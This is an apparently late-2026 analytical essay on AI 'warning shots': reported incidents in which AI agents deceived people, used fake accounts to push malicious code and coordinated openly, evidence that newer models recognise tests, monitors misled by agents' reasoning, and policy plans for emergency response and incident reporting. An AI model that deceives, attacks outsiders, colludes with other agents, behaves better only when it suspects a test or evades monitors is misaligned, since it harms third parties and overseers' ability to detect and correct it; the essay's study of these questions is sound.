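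The incident is good evidence that a capable model may attempt serious deception without being able to get away with it. In Kokotajlo's terms, Mythos 5 was willing to deceive people before it was good at judging whether it would succeed. Shah's second kind of warning has now happened, at least in a mild form.

The agent's behavior is much weaker evidence against the hiding argument, because AISI concluded that the agent was trying to finish the task it had been set. A system whose goal expires at the end of an exercise gains nothing by waiting years for a better opportunity, so it will tend to act rashly and in plain view. The hiding argument is about systems with lasting goals. Developers could see many failures from systems with short-lived goals and still get no warning about systems with lasting ones.

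The agents started separately but also worked together. One left messages on GitHub, the site hosting the project, offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise and explaining how to use accounts it had left behind. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Hubinger had worried that similar systems would coordinate to avoid early exposure, but these agents coordinated openly, in messages anyone could read.

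### How often such incidents happen, and who notices

This was one of several incidents that became public within weeks of one another that summer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists it beside the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach, cases at Anthropic, and a press report that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

Anthropic has looked hardest for cases involving its own models. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, which had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic then ran an automated filter over about 481 million records of model activity, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter selected, and found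 nothing else as severe.

The search suggests that serious cases were rare at Anthropic in 2026 and occurred mainly where someone had asked a model to hack and had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Four cases in 481 million records is not a useful rate, though, because in most of those records the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything.

It also shows how easily people can miss a warning. Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth incident, which took place in January 2026. The company found it only in August, while assembling records for an outside evaluator. AISI noticed its own incident because a general security system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had been monitoring the exercise for misconduct as it ran. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have learned of the attack later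 or from somebody else.

### Why newer Claude models attacked less

AISI next investigated whether the July attack was a one-off. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) first returned Mythos 5 to the moment before it submitted the malicious code, this time with a simulated internet. Agents on long tasks rely on written summaries of their earlier work. The team added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who wasn't part of the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

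Yet when the researchers added enough of this information and asked the model directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. A developer who relied on asking models what they thought was acceptable would have had no warning, because the model gave the right answer.

The team then built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and ran eight models through them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

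| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Anthropic's models did much better in alignment tests after Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were being tested much more often. Mythos 5 had done so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the models' awareness of the test.

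If training caused the fall, it is simply good news. Claude models would produce fewer warning shots because they had become less dangerous, and future incidents would come mostly from other companies' models, older systems and human misuse.

If the newer models are only better at spotting tests, the danger is as great as before and researchers have lost their safest way of detecting it. The next warning would then more likely come from a model in real use, where it could do more damage and would be harder to control. Carlsmith predicted this pattern in 2021.

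Spotting tests is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose Mythos 5.1 had the same underlying tendency to attack as Mythos 5, but always held back when it suspected a test. To bring its attack rate down from 60% to 0.3%, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. Some real improvement seems more likely than such near-perfect detection, but this rough calculation isn't conclusive, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in the reasoning that researchers read.

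OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, from no attacks to 32%. Growing skill may be one reason. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to set up an account, and a more capable model would overcome more of these. However, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results were fabricated, and it might behave better if it thought real people were involved. Suspicion can also have the opposite effect, because a model may behave better than usual when it thinks its conduct is being examined.

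The eight models' results also count against the strongest form of Hubinger's view. Models from the same company, released close together, ranged from 60% to zero. If dangerous systems differ that much, some will probably make noticeable mistakes while others avoid detection. But this holds only if the differences are real, and some may reflect how well each model recognised the test.

Misconduct may become harder to spot. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One common method is to have a second AI read an agent's reasoning and look for bad intentions. Mythos 5 often convinced itself on poor evidence that its target was part of the exercise. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI assistant as evidence of this, though many human programmers also use such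 files. A monitor that accepted this reasoning would have seen nothing wrong.

### What the 75% should be now

The probability of "some alarming event" is now close to 100%, because AI agents attacked real people and organisations in 2026, and their developers and a government institute published the details. The attacks also came early enough to be useful, unless the point of no return has already passed unnoticed. Larsen's figure of below 10% was much too low for events of this kind, although it is not far from Shah's 20% for a failed takeover.

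To reveal the danger that matters, an event would have to show a capable AI knowingly working against its developers for a goal of its own, clearly enough that people could not blame a badly designed test. The July attack meets only part of this standard. Mythos 5 showed technical skill and deceived people, but it did so to complete an assigned task, and it often maintained that its target was simulated.

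Existing forecasts are only a loose guide to how likely such an event is. Shah's figures suggest a probability between 20% and 60%. *Conditional Trees* reports somewhat higher forecasts, 32% from superforecasters and 66% from experts, for a costly case of deception by 2030. Neither group was considering only doomed worlds. The events of 2026 are a reason for a higher estimate, since they show that capable models can act rashly and that developers sometimes admit it. Reasons for a lower estimate are that newer models are skilled at recognising tests and that doomed worlds probably contain more systems capable of hiding.

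About 40% seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that a revealing event comes in time, though 20% and 60% are both easy to defend. Either 100% or 40% can replace Lifland's 75%, provided the later steps refer to the same kind of event. A forecaster who uses 100% has to estimate what advocates could achieve after incidents like those of 2026, while one who uses 40% can assume advocates have much stronger evidence.

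## What makes an incident change minds

Lifland's chain goes straight from a warning shot to a plan for responding to it, but in between, people have to notice the event, connect it with AI and want something done about AI as a result. An August 2026 framework, posted on LessWrong by supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development, lists eight conditions that affect whether this happens.

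| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people now know about AI |
| Timely | It comes while an effective preventive response is still possible |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
| Sudden | The harm arrives fast enough for people to experience it as a single moment |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what the audience believed, by too much to dismiss as bad luck |
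| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it |
| Backlash | It makes people hostile to further AI development, not keener on it |
| Response available | Well-placed advocates have a legitimate policy ready |

"Likely" and "timely" belong to Lifland's first step, and "response available" to the second. The other five fill the gap between them.

Those five conditions tend to occur together, since an event that shocks people has usually surprised them too. They are also not all strictly necessary. According to the framework, a society could wake up to a gradual change, though this would be much harder. Giving each condition a 70% chance and multiplying to get 17% would therefore be another case of the multiple-stage fallacy.

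Attribution depends only on what people believe, so a blackout could work as a warning if the public wrongly blamed it on AI. A real AI attack could not work as one if investigators put it down to faulty equipment.

### A pandemic made with AI's help

Someone could use an AI model to design a dangerous pathogen and then release it. The framework describes this as already plausible. Current models have increased the number of people who could do such work, companies' safeguards are imperfect, and nobody can reliably safeguard a model that anyone may download and alter. The event would also be visceral, sudden and unexpected, which explains why pandemics come up so often in discussions of warning shots.

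A severe pandemic could take up all of a government's attention while AI companies carried on much as before, so the emergency might use up the time left to prevent something worse.

Attribution is a bigger problem. Scientists still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. Showing that AI had helped would be harder still, because the pathogen might carry no sign of it. The best evidence would probably be the attacker's conversations with the model. But a company might keep those conversations only if its filters had marked them as dangerous, and filters that failed to stop the attacker could easily have missed them. The company might also prefer to say nothing. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, or avoid monitored models.

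Even a proven link might not produce a backlash. Doctors and scientists would probably be using AI to fight the disease, and the obvious remedy would be better pandemic preparation, which governments neglected even after COVID-19. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI companies arguing that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

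### An attack on infrastructure

Hackers disrupted essential services before capable AI agents existed. In 2015 they cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 a ransomware attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to suspend fuel deliveries to the southeastern United States.

The pipeline attack did no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's control systems, but drivers queued for petrol, prices rose and the White House stepped in. The Ukrainian attack was technically more sophisticated, but it made little impression outside the security profession. People seem to respond more to disruption of ordinary life than to the attacker's skill.

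AI agents have since carried out serious intrusions. In 2025, Anthropic partly disrupted an operation in which an agent running on the company's Claude model did most of the work. In 2025 and 2026, attackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies.

Both cases suggest that attribution would be easier than after a pandemic. In Mexico, the speed of the code changes revealed the agents' involvement, and Anthropic could see what its own model had done. But investigators will not always have an answer while the public is still paying attention. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, investigators did not immediately establish whether AI had played a part.

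Surprising people is harder, because experts and film-makers have predicted such attacks for years. To change many people's beliefs, an attack would have to do exceptional damage or reveal an AI ability that few had thought possible.

The likely reaction is again a demand for more AI. After the 2025 operation, Anthropic justified continuing to develop models that attackers could misuse in this way by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. Anthropic has an interest in that argument, but it is partly right, because a water company does need good tools for finding its own weaknesses if attackers already have capable models. According to the framework, most of the backlash would probably turn into spending on defence, unless the disruption became so severe and persistent that people stopped believing defenders could keep up. If a hostile state were responsible, the public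 would probably direct its anger at that state.

These two cases don't justify pessimism about every kind of warning shot. In both, people misuse AI, so a natural reply is that better-behaved people should have more of it. That reply would be less convincing if developers caught an AI system working against them. The framework leaves rogue AI for later work, so it does not yet cover the kind of event that would reveal the most.

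### Whether people need a frame first

Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, argues that an event persuades only people who already have a way of understanding it.

Elmore imagines a hospital AI that decides costs and suffering would be lowest if intensive-care patients were dead, and kills several thousand of them. The news arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some of those who accept the truth start debating end-of-life care.

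According to Elmore, a warning works when people already know that such an event would be evidence of an urgent danger from AI, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next.

Elmore's own example is ChatGPT, which hurt nobody. Elmore knew the arguments among linguists about whether a machine could learn language without built-in rules of grammar. Seeing a computer hold a conversation suggested to Elmore that simply making such systems larger would make them much more capable than expected. Elmore left a job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months.

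This account is consistent with the requirement that a warning be unexpected. Elmore already accepted that a talking computer would mean dangerous AI was close, but did not expect to see one so soon. It would have seemed like a clever toy to someone who had never made that connection, and anyone who already expected talking computers would have learned nothing from it. An incident is therefore most likely to persuade people who accept what it would mean but doubt that it will happen.

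One person's change of career is weak evidence for a general theory. Still, many people saw the same chatbot and simply started using it, which is what we would expect if Elmore's argument is right.

Even experts may not agree on what they have seen. According to Elmore, AI safety researchers used to agree that deceptive alignment would be a reason to stop development at once. When an Anthropic experiment produced something like it, they argued about whether it was what they had meant, and the researchers who ran the experiment criticised journalists for misleading coverage. Elmore regards this as a wasted opportunity, though the researchers may also have been honestly correcting exaggerated reports. Either way, the dispute weakens a popular proposal to get politicians to agree in advance on what would count as a warning, because they could keep to the agreement and still deny that an event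 met its terms.

A divided audience makes it harder for an incident to change minds. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* points out that political groups now live in different realities, each shaped by its own algorithm. They might not agree on what happened, let alone what it meant.

### The chatbot people laughed at

The public reaction to Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 prompted Gwern's objection that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* recounts that the chatbot threatened users, called them liars, and told one man it was in love with him, then argued when he said he loved his wife.

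Many people found this funny. They set the chatbot's outbursts to music and shared jokes about "Sydney", the name it used for itself. Gwern thinks people will react the same way to most early warnings, because a system too weak to carry out its threats will usually look incompetent or even endearing. Adults who laugh when a small child threatens to kill them know that nearly all children grow up to be decent, but nobody has that assurance about AI.

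Developers then patch the behaviour, users get used to what remains, and the next case is no longer news. Gwern compares this to the **normalisation of deviance** that precedes many industrial accidents. Workers get away with a fault or a broken rule, conclude that the danger was exaggerated, and carry on until several faults coincide and cause an accident. Investigators then find a long list of warnings that everyone had an incentive to ignore.

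Gwern also points to the nuclear near misses of the Cold War. Some people think they show how close the world came to disaster, while others take them as proof that the safeguards worked, since no war followed.

Bing is an imperfect example, however, because the amused reaction may have been roughly right. *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* tentatively suggests that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story it had seen before and had not developed goals of its own. In that case, people were wrong only if they assumed that all later strange behaviour would be equally harmless.

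### Whether fear is enough

Lifland thinks a warning shot can be useful without resembling the real danger. This offers a way around both Elmore's and Gwern's arguments, because the public would only have to be frightened and would not need to understand misaligned AI.

A warning shot helps most when the remedy for the visible harm also reduces the danger from misaligned AI. A halt to training more powerful models would limit both future cyberweapons and future misaligned systems, so people who fear either could support it. But after a pandemic or a cyberattack, people are most likely to demand faster vaccine production or AI tools for cyber defenders, which would do little about a misaligned system.

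Advocates would therefore have to persuade frightened officials to choose a broad measure over an obvious one. That still takes some understanding, but only from the officials and their advisers, whom advocates can brief beforehand. Elmore's three conditions are much easier to meet for a few hundred people than for a whole population, so Lifland's route looks plausible where a small group can make the decision, but much less so where the decision needs lasting public support.

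### How much evidence would move a sceptic

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie proposed a demanding definition of a convincing warning shot. It must leave more than half of policymakers wanting to stop AI development.

Few events could meet this standard. A respondent in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* objects to a similar one, which requires half of all sceptics to change their minds, because COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning about worse pandemics and there might never again be a warning shot for any existential risk. The respondent still expects AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert, and thinks such events would convince most people that there is a serious problem. Many policymakers could be convinced of this and still not want AI development to stop.

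An incident convincing enough to change minds might come too late. One researcher told Segerie they would change their mind only if an AI took control of a data centre, and Segerie thought it would probably be too late to respond by then.

Segerie cited the Forecasting Research Institute's work with concerned and sceptical forecasters to show how hard sceptics are to move. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results and confirms Segerie's figure. The typical sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%. That estimate would rise to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory.

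The table gives the median answers for this event and three others that could happen by 2030. The concerned group's starting estimate was 25%.

| Event | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does | Concerned group: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 25% |
| Two AI disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 17% |
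| One AI disaster that kills over 10,000 people or costs over $10 billion | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
| Superforecasters come to put the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 28% |

In the published results, the sceptics' median estimate given the pair of disasters was 0.32% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 1.3% when they spent about an hour. Their answer about self-replication also rose with the extra time, from 0.25% to 1%. Sceptics may therefore be easier to move than their first reactions suggest, although the group had only 11 members, who answered in spring 2023. Segerie later wrote that the pair of disasters would raise the sceptics' estimate only to 0.25%, but that is the published figure for the single disaster.

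A 1% risk is ten times the starting figure, and several sceptics did not regard it as small, though Segerie thought it was still not much. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity. Someone can support strict regulation without thinking catastrophe likely, so Segerie's test, which is about what policymakers want, might be easier to pass than these probabilities imply.

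Further evidence could also add up. If one discovery multiplies the odds a sceptic gives to catastrophe by ten, three independent discoveries of equal strength would raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to about 50%. Real incidents would rarely be independent, though, so a second demonstration of self-replication, for example, would add little to the first.

The answers about self-replication also support Elmore's argument that people interpret events through what they already believe. One sceptic expected that the models would barely have these abilities, and thought discovering them would lead people to strengthen safeguards. Some of the concerned group would become less worried too, because the discovery would show that evaluators were catching problems in time. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that participants who thought AI was safe were imagining milder versions of each event.

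Other people's opinions mattered a great deal. A change of mind among superforecasters was the most informative possible event by 2030 for the sceptics, and would raise the sceptics' estimate as much as the discovery of self-replicating AI. If prominent alignment researchers became much less worried, the typical sceptic's estimate would not change, while the concerned group's would fall to 6%. An incident may therefore persuade sceptics mainly through people they already trust, and a campaign led only by alignment researchers could fail even with strong evidence.

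The project also gives Lifland some support. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during it, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's abilities had been enough to start the discussion without a disaster.

### Habituation and false alarms

People also get used to danger that grows gradually. The framework's term for this is "frog boiling", after the story of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating.

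Armed robots are their clearest example. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response. In April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines, and the press covered such assaults as defence-industry news. Each step looked like a small extension of the last. Ukraine's General Staff also credited robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, a visible benefit that would make other armies want them too.

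Suppose, as a simple model, that people react only to an incident at least three times as bad as the worst one they have already accepted. If each incident is twice as bad as the one before, the damage can grow more than a thousandfold in ten steps without any reaction, even though the same increase in a single step would cause an outcry.

This makes it less certain that a series of small incidents could gradually persuade people. The incidents may do so if someone records them and explains how they are connected. But if developers patch each problem and news coverage fades, people may only learn to expect the next incident. Elmore believes this has already happened with self-replication, which had seemed the best remaining chance of a clear warning until AI passed that point without much public response.

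Frequent alarms can also damage the reputation of the people who raise them. Suppose serious harm follows half of a reliable advocacy group's alarms within a year, but only one in twenty of an unreliable group's. If an official initially thinks a group is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, three alarms with no such harm should lower the official's estimate that it is reliable from 50% to 13%.

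Even a real warning shot can look like a false alarm afterwards, but advocates can reduce the damage by saying exactly what an incident shows. If they say that a model has deceived its developers but that they don't expect it to do serious harm, a year without such harm will not count against them. Replying to Elmore, one reader suggested that advocates should also hold back some proposals until an event made those proposals sound reasonable. Elmore agreed that it was useful to have proposals ready, but said people would not interpret an event as advocates hoped unless someone had laid the groundwork first.

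### What this does to the estimate

Lifland's 35% for influence has to include the chance that a warning fails to register in any of these ways, so adding recognition as a fifth step would count that chance twice. Suppose advocates have a 10% chance of getting their plan carried out if no incident registers as a warning about AI. If there is a 50% chance that at least one does, their chance of success in that case must be 60% for the overall chance to be 35%. If there is only a 30% chance that at least one does, it must be 93%.

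For pandemics and cyberattacks, 30% seems more accurate than 50%, because both tend to increase demand for AI. If these are the only warnings people get, 35% looks too high, because it would require advocates to succeed 93% of the time, which hardly any could expect to do. The 35% figure is easier to defend if developers catch an AI system working against them, since the public could not so easily blame a terrorist or a foreign state.

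## Whether a response plan is ready

If an incident alarms the public and most people accept that AI caused it, officials will want to act within days or weeks. They can choose only from proposals that already exist or that someone can write very quickly. Lifland gave a 50% chance that the alignment community or effective altruists would have a plan for responding well. Far more plans exist now than in 2022, but few deal with the first days of an emergency.

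### Why the plan has to come first

The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues get onto the US government's agenda, described three largely independent processes, or streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem for government to solve. In the policy stream, specialists draft and debate proposals, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. Major change becomes likely when all three streams come together during a policy window, and a persistent advocate is usually needed to connect them.

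In Kingdon's terms, a warning shot acts mainly on the problem stream. It may also change the public mood, but it cannot supply a workable proposal. A policy window can close because attention moves elsewhere, because the officials who cared leave their posts, or because nobody has a solution to offer. Lawyers and technical experts need time to find faults in a proposal, and legislators are more likely to support an idea they have heard before. Advocates who start drafting after the event may therefore finish after the window has closed.

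Events in Congress in 2026 fit this account. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they introduced its rules for the most advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach was already public. The same day, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on another House bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. FRONTIER's sponsors could respond to the new alarm with a text that critics had already examined. But the breach was not the only cause of the change of mood in Washington, which Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and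 the model's unprecedented cyber abilities.

Kingdon also observed that a window can close because officials believe they have dealt with the problem. A weak plan can therefore do harm if it is ready first. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes this objection to a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), under the bill the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on.

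Whether Hashim is right depends on what Congress would otherwise pass. A weak law is better than none, but it could be a serious setback if it keeps Congress from passing a strong one.

### What a usable plan contains

An emergency plan needs a trigger, an observable event that puts it into effect. "A model has copied itself to a computer outside the company" is a good trigger because an engineer can check it. Many current proposals use broader language. In November 2026, California's governor published recommendations that include power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and federal legislators proposed similar power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that these conditions are matters of judgement and that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would meet them. Broad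 wording lets officials respond to events nobody foresaw, but it also lets a company's lawyers dispute whether the power applies while the danger grows.

Somebody must also have the authority to act. A company can switch off its own model but not a competitor's, and a US agency can give orders to a laboratory in California but not to one in another country. The plan should name the official who decides and a deputy in case that official is unavailable. Both need a way to find out what is happening inside the company without relying on what it chooses to show them.

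Immediately after a warning shot, the developer might have to isolate the model, preserve the records of what it did, stop related training runs and warn everyone else who uses it. Officials will hesitate to shut the model down if hospitals and banks depend on it, and these services will probably depend on it more by the time a serious warning shot occurs. Bureau of AI uses the term "paper control" for a shutdown order that nobody can carry out. A usable plan would therefore identify in advance which services could fall back on an older model, and someone would have tested the switch.

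Finally, the plan needs measures that will last after the public stops paying attention. If an emergency order lapses after 30 days, the people who want to keep it have to win a second political fight, probably with less public support. An order that stays in force until the developer meets stated safety conditions puts the burden on the developer instead. A permanent office with its own staff and budget can also keep pressing for changes long after the news coverage ends.

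### The plans available in late 2026

The most drastic proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) recommend that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. Governments would later use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems. The moratorium would last until researchers were justifiably confident that work could resume safely, which might take decades.

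Barnett and Scher separate the ability to halt from a halt itself because more people could support the first. An official who thinks a halt is unnecessary today may still want to be able to order one, and the same monitoring would help against terrorists. But in May 2025 Barnett and Scher, two of the strongest advocates of a halt, did not yet have a plan for the emergency that might lead to one. Their document is a research agenda with about 400 questions, including what a suitable emergency response plan would be for governments and AI projects, and which computing equipment governments would have to monitor after a halt began, and how.

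Researchers at the institute followed this in November 2025 with a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computation anyone could use to train a model. Members would check compliance by tracking AI chips and inspecting how they were used, and would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing, safe AI. The researchers thought the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it then, but warned that new training methods could weaken it and that countries lacked the political will to adopt it.

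Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general halt as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, called instead for slower improvement so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles:

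- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders would test the models and audit the companies;
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's;
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement;
- government and industry would control the pace of progress at the frontier.

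The speed limit might be a 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The government would also be able to block risky training. These are mostly rules for normal operation. They could make an emergency less likely, and the evaluators might notice one early, but the proposals do not include instructions for the day after an incident. Amodei describes them as an early outline.

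*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more developed proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This is a change for FRONTIER, whose July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, as Policy Gradients explains.

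Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would have to meet government safety standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could also limit how fast a company's models became more capable and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

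| Proposal | Main measures | Power in an emergency | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Monitoring of AI development, then a worldwide moratorium | A global stop, once the means exist | Research agenda |
| Draft international agreement | Limits on training and research, checked by tracking chips | Limits on further development | Draft text, not in force |
| Amodei's five principles | Risk assessment, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits | Government could block risky training | Early outline |
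| FRONTIER | Independent evaluation and incident reporting | Government could block a dangerous model | Revised bill |
| MONITOR | Approval before release | Government could block a dangerous model | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators, safety standards, liability, limits on growth in capabilities | Halting orders almost as soon as the law passed | Discussion draft |

SAFE AI comes closest to a complete plan. It has an official with authority, an immediate power and lasting measures, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem. If a warning shot happened in the meantime, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model but would lack most of the standards and inspectors that should inform the decision.

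The text is also very new. The sponsors of SAFE AI published their draft on 2 December, and Schiff introduced MONITOR the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Earlier bills have moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### When a company has to report an incident

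A response plan cannot start unless someone with authority hears about the event. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reporting rules would catch the incidents they are meant for. The paper develops eight criteria, based partly on rules from public health, finance and aviation, and applies them to ten AI incidents.

An assessor applies their criteria in order, first asking whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the rules cover it. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation, meaning an internationally coordinated response, even if nobody has been harmed. These are a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone taking a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. The later criteria cover patterns of related incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread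 across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. Of the ten incidents, five qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three did not qualify for any international response.

Gomez and colleagues found that under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, companies mostly don't have to report an incident until it has caused harm. All four of the EU law's categories of serious incident require harm, though violations of fundamental rights are a partial exception. In California, the only reporting trigger that clearly doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls.

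This works poorly for dangers that grow unnoticed. The international health rules avoid the problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring countries to report even a single case.

The laws also tend to treat each incident separately. Gomez and colleagues describe how xAI's Grok model produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at its peak. Each image might rate as moderate harm, but millions together would rate as severe or catastrophic. EU rules deal with this by requiring banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a cause. Financial firms also monitor fraud losses and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. A regulator could monitor the rate of unauthorised actions by AI agents in the same way, which would help counter people's tendency to get used to each small increase.

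Ten incidents are enough to reveal gaps in the rules but not to measure how often the rules would fail. The researchers' own criteria may have gaps too. Under those criteria, a case in which an autonomous agent showed strategic misalignment rated only an alert, even though it is the closest of the ten to the danger behind default doom.

Legislators have begun to move away from requiring harm before an incident must be reported, though not consistently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the Great American AI Act draft dropped the requirement but also left out models that deceive their developers. According to Bureau of AI, the revised FRONTIER Act would extend reporting to model deception and add civil penalties for near misses. If those penalties punished the near miss itself and not just a failure to report it, companies would have a reason to hide what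 regulators most need to know. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

### If someone stole a model's weights

Suppose a developer's security team finds that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Nobody knows who the intruder is, and nothing harmful has happened yet.

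On Gomez and colleagues' reading of SB 53, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in California, because stolen weights count only if they lead to death, injury or property damage. The EU AI Act would also generally require a report only if the theft caused harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter, and companies that sign it are expected to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights. If the model had instead tricked its developer and copied itself out, California's rule on deception by models could require a report, even though the same weights would be missing.

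If a developer can lawfully keep a theft of model weights secret, the theft may never become a warning shot, because the public won't hear of it. There is also a strong case for reporting such a theft early, because the time to intervene may be short, the eventual harm could be severe and irreversible, and the developer cannot see what the thief does with the copy. The criteria of Gomez and colleagues would call for escalating the theft at once, but an assessor who read their opening question, whether AI was a cause, too narrowly might dismiss a theft by human hackers before reaching the rule about weights.

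The emergency powers in the congressional proposals cover the developer's model. If someone had stolen a copy, an order to stop using the model would leave that copy running and might deprive defenders of a useful tool. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would also have to show an imminent risk of harm above the damage or casualty threshold, which would be difficult without knowing the thief's intentions.

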